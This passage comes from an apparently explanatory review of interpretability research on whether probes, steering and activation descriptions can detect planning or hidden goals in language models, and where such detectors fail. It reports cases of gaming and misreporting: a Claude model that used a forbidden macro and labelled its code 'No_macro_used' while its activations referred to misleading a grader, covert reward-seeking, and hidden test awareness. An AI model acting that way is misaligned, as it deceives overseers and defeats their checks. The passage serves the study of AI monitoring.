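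Linear probes can also predict a model's choice of action. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov et al., 2026) studied whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, such as a search engine or a calculator. For Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, probes predicted this before the first token of reasoning with a score above 0.9, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. Some of this predictability probably comes from the request itself. For example, if a user asks for a song and the only available tool sets the volume, the model shouldn't call it.

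A probe can also appear to detect the answer a model will give when it is detecting an option the model is about to mention. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers. They applied probes at the token just before a model first mentioned a wrong candidate, using only responses that ended in the right answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe trained to predict the next candidate mentioned was right 96.6% of the time, while the same kind of probe trained to predict the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, where chance was 18.6%.

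The same thing could happen with a harmful option. Just before a model writes "I could delete the logs, but that would be wrong", its activations must represent deleting the logs. A detector that fires at that point has correctly found the option but not an intention to choose it.

Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Qwen3-8B. They tested the model in reasoning mode on MMLU questions, using a probe that could combine information from all the preceding reasoning. The probe predicted the final answer much better than the next mention. Because the model, the task and the probe all changed, it isn't yet clear which of them reversed the result. Their causal interventions also failed the study's own checks, so the experiments don't show when either model commits to its answer.

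### Can reasoning change an early answer?

An early answer is binding if the model keeps it regardless of the reasoning that follows. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) examined this in five instruction-tuned models with up to nine billion parameters. They used yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence contains an anachronism.

Probes at the last token before the reasoning predicted the answer almost perfectly for questions about anachronisms and social conduct. They did worst on logical deduction, scoring between 0.69 and 0.88 on a scale from 0.5 to 1. Reasoning generally improved the models' accuracy most on logical deduction, so they probably worked out more of the answer as they wrote.

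Cox and colleagues then replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, this changed at most 20% of the answers. But when they substituted reasoning that implied the wrong answer, the models changed 52% to 78% of their answers about anachronisms. The early answer was therefore usually enough without written reasoning, but contrary reasoning could often override it. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as "held defeasibly".

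Steering the models along the direction the probe had found often reversed their answers, and did so more often than steering along random directions of equal size. Sometimes a model invented a false premise to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. In other cases it reasoned correctly and then gave a conclusion that didn't follow.

Esakkiraja and colleagues had similar results with tool calls. At the strongest setting, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", the steered model set the volume to 100 and justified this in its reasoning. A steering vector from an unrelated true-or-false task never changed a decision.

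Neither experiment isolates the effect of the early answer, though. Both teams derived their steering vectors from activations before the reasoning, but added them at every token the model generated, including those that expressed the final choice. The vectors could have influenced the choice directly, even if whatever the model stored beforehand had no effect. In Qwen3-4B, steering also worked better with reasoning switched on, which suggests that some of the effect passed through the reasoning. A cleaner test would change the activations only before the reasoning starts.

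Cox and colleagues tested only one reasoning model, GPT-OSS with 20 billion parameters. Its early answers were harder to decode than other models' on every task except anachronisms, and even there steering had a negligible effect. An accurate early prediction may therefore have little influence on a reasoning model's final answer, much as a chess network can represent a winning line and still play another move. But Esakkiraja and colleagues changed the decisions of two reasoning models with a similar method, so not all reasoning models resist steering.

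### Plans that a detector can miss

A detector usually reads one position at a time, while a plan may be spread over many. Boppana and colleagues found that ordinary linear probes, which read a single token, predicted the final answer barely better than chance, while probes that combined many tokens succeeded on the same task. The information at one position may also have arrived by several routes. Ma and Rui detected no effect from any single rhyme-carrying attention head in Gemma-3-27B, and could measure the heads' effect only by patching several at once.

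Tools built on a dictionary can also lack a feature for the plan. In the subtraction problems about dogs, Hanna and Ameisen found features for the answers 1, 2 and 3 more often than for larger numbers. They couldn't tell whether Qwen3 represents larger numbers differently or the transcoder had failed to capture them. They at least knew which answer to look for in each problem, whereas someone auditing a model for an unknown goal wouldn't know that a feature was missing.

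Some plans may not exist until the model needs them. Qwen3 usually retrieves its rhyme near the end of the second line, so a detector at the line break would find little there that the model uses. Similarly, a model could begin a coding task with no harmful plan and form one only when it comes across a password. Examining the prompt more carefully wouldn't reveal that plan, so the detector would have to run throughout the task, which increases false alarms.

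A hidden goal might also never produce a single word that reveals it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing the causes of a broader action, such as a refusal or a particular recommendation. Researchers would first need to find a direction in the activations that corresponds to the action, and could then build an attribution graph back from it. This has rarely been done. Even with this method, a model that pursued a goal through many harmless-looking actions would be hard to catch.

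### What researchers have read from recent Claude models

Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, provide some of the most detailed public evidence from large commercial models. They are trained to produce descriptions from which another copy of the model can reconstruct the activation, which doesn't directly ensure that the descriptions are true. The descriptions contain some false details, such as phrases that never appeared in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred over several tokens.

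During training, Claude Mythos Preview received a programming task that forbade macros. It used one anyway and added a variable named `No_macro_used`, set to true. Descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, which its written output never mentioned. A safety team would want to find this sort of hidden reasoning. But the evidence consists of the activation descriptions and the suspicious behaviour, and no intervention showed that the reasoning about the grader caused the model to add the variable.

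Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did test causation in a simpler case. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then steered the model at one token in the formula, using an edited description in which even numbers brought a penalty instead. The model gave odd numbers more often with this steering than when they steered it with a random vector.

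The edit replaced "reward" with "penalty" and didn't promote any particular number, so it probably changed information that the model used to make its choice. This is better evidence that the model used the information than the rabbit-to-mouse experiment, where the edited description contained the target word. However, the information was about how the reward works, not a plan to obtain it. The descriptions also suggested that the model was still considering both odd and even answers.

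Other results measure only how often something is present. Anthropic reports signs of unspoken test awareness in 16% of tests for destructive coding, 26% of problems from a standard coding benchmark, and less than 1% of ordinary conversations. In a separate experiment, automated auditors investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The auditors identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them. The autoencoders clearly helped, but the auditors still usually missed a motive that was known to be there.

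The method writes hundreds of tokens about every activation, so it takes too much compute to run on everything a model does. Large-scale monitoring of Mythos Preview's training, described in Anthropic's system card for the model, required a method that uses less compute. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the card, describes a system that flagged transcripts in which a feature reached the 99th percentile of its activity. It found cases of strategic manipulation and of bypassing security. A percentile threshold always flags something, so people still have to check what the model did.

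The summary also describes an analysis in which positive emotions made destructive actions more common. This goes beyond detection, although it concerns emotions rather than plans.

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. According to Digital Applied (2026), it reports hidden awareness of grading in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where the risk of gaming the grader was high. The awareness was actively exploitative in 6% of episodes. It affected how the model presented its work, for example through hedging, but not the code itself. Even a monitor that detected this awareness perfectly would therefore have exaggerated the problem roughly fourfold if it treated every instance as a plan to cheat.

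### Does training push models to plan?

Ordinary next-token training puts limited pressure on a model to plan, because the training text supplies the next word whatever the model predicted. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it still makes its next prediction from text containing the correct "an".

In reinforcement learning, the model usually has to continue from its own words. In the simplest version, training changes the weights in the direction

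$$\mathbb{E}\left[ R(y) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response the model wrote, $\pi_\theta$ the probability the model gives each token and $R(y)$ the reward for the whole response. The same reward multiplies the term for every token, which is how an early word gets credit for a good ending. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this may give models more reason to plan.

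But a reasoning model can also plan visibly, by writing down its plan and reading it again later, which may be easier than keeping it in activations. Cox and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes answers depend more on the written reasoning, which would explain why steering failed on GPT-OSS. But they also suggest that training may favour reasoning that merely justifies an answer the model is already confident of, since working it out again wastes computation.

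The available comparisons don't show which effect is larger. Instruction tuning improved some kinds of planning in Qwen3 and slightly weakened others, but it involves more than reinforcement learning. A better experiment would test the same model for backward planning before and after reinforcement learning, with and without a written chain of thought.

Researchers also disagree about how much models already plan. Hanna and Ameisen consider planning weak in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, where they rarely found plans reaching several tokens ahead. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal and find signs of it in models from one billion parameters upwards. Much of this disagreement comes from their different standards for backward planning. By the stricter standard, there is little evidence of long plans in these open models.

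Maar and colleagues point to a possible exception. When a prompt suggests a wrong answer, models often write reasoning that leads to it. Maar and colleagues count this as planning because the model must have had the answer before it wrote the reasoning. Such a plan could extend over hundreds of tokens. However, the suggested answer remains in the prompt, so the model could look it up at each step without storing a plan, just as it can look back at the word it has to rhyme with. Hanna and Ameisen couldn't study this behaviour because the Qwen3 models they used did poorly on such complex tasks.

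Both teams found stronger planning in larger models on at least some of their tests, so weak evidence of planning in small models should not reassure us much about large ones, especially after extensive reinforcement learning. The detailed public studies of rhyme cover only Claude 3.5 Haiku and open models with at most 70 billion parameters, all well behind the current frontier. The only published evidence on rhyme in Opus 4.6 is the carrot couplet, and Opus 4.6 is no longer among Anthropic's most capable models.
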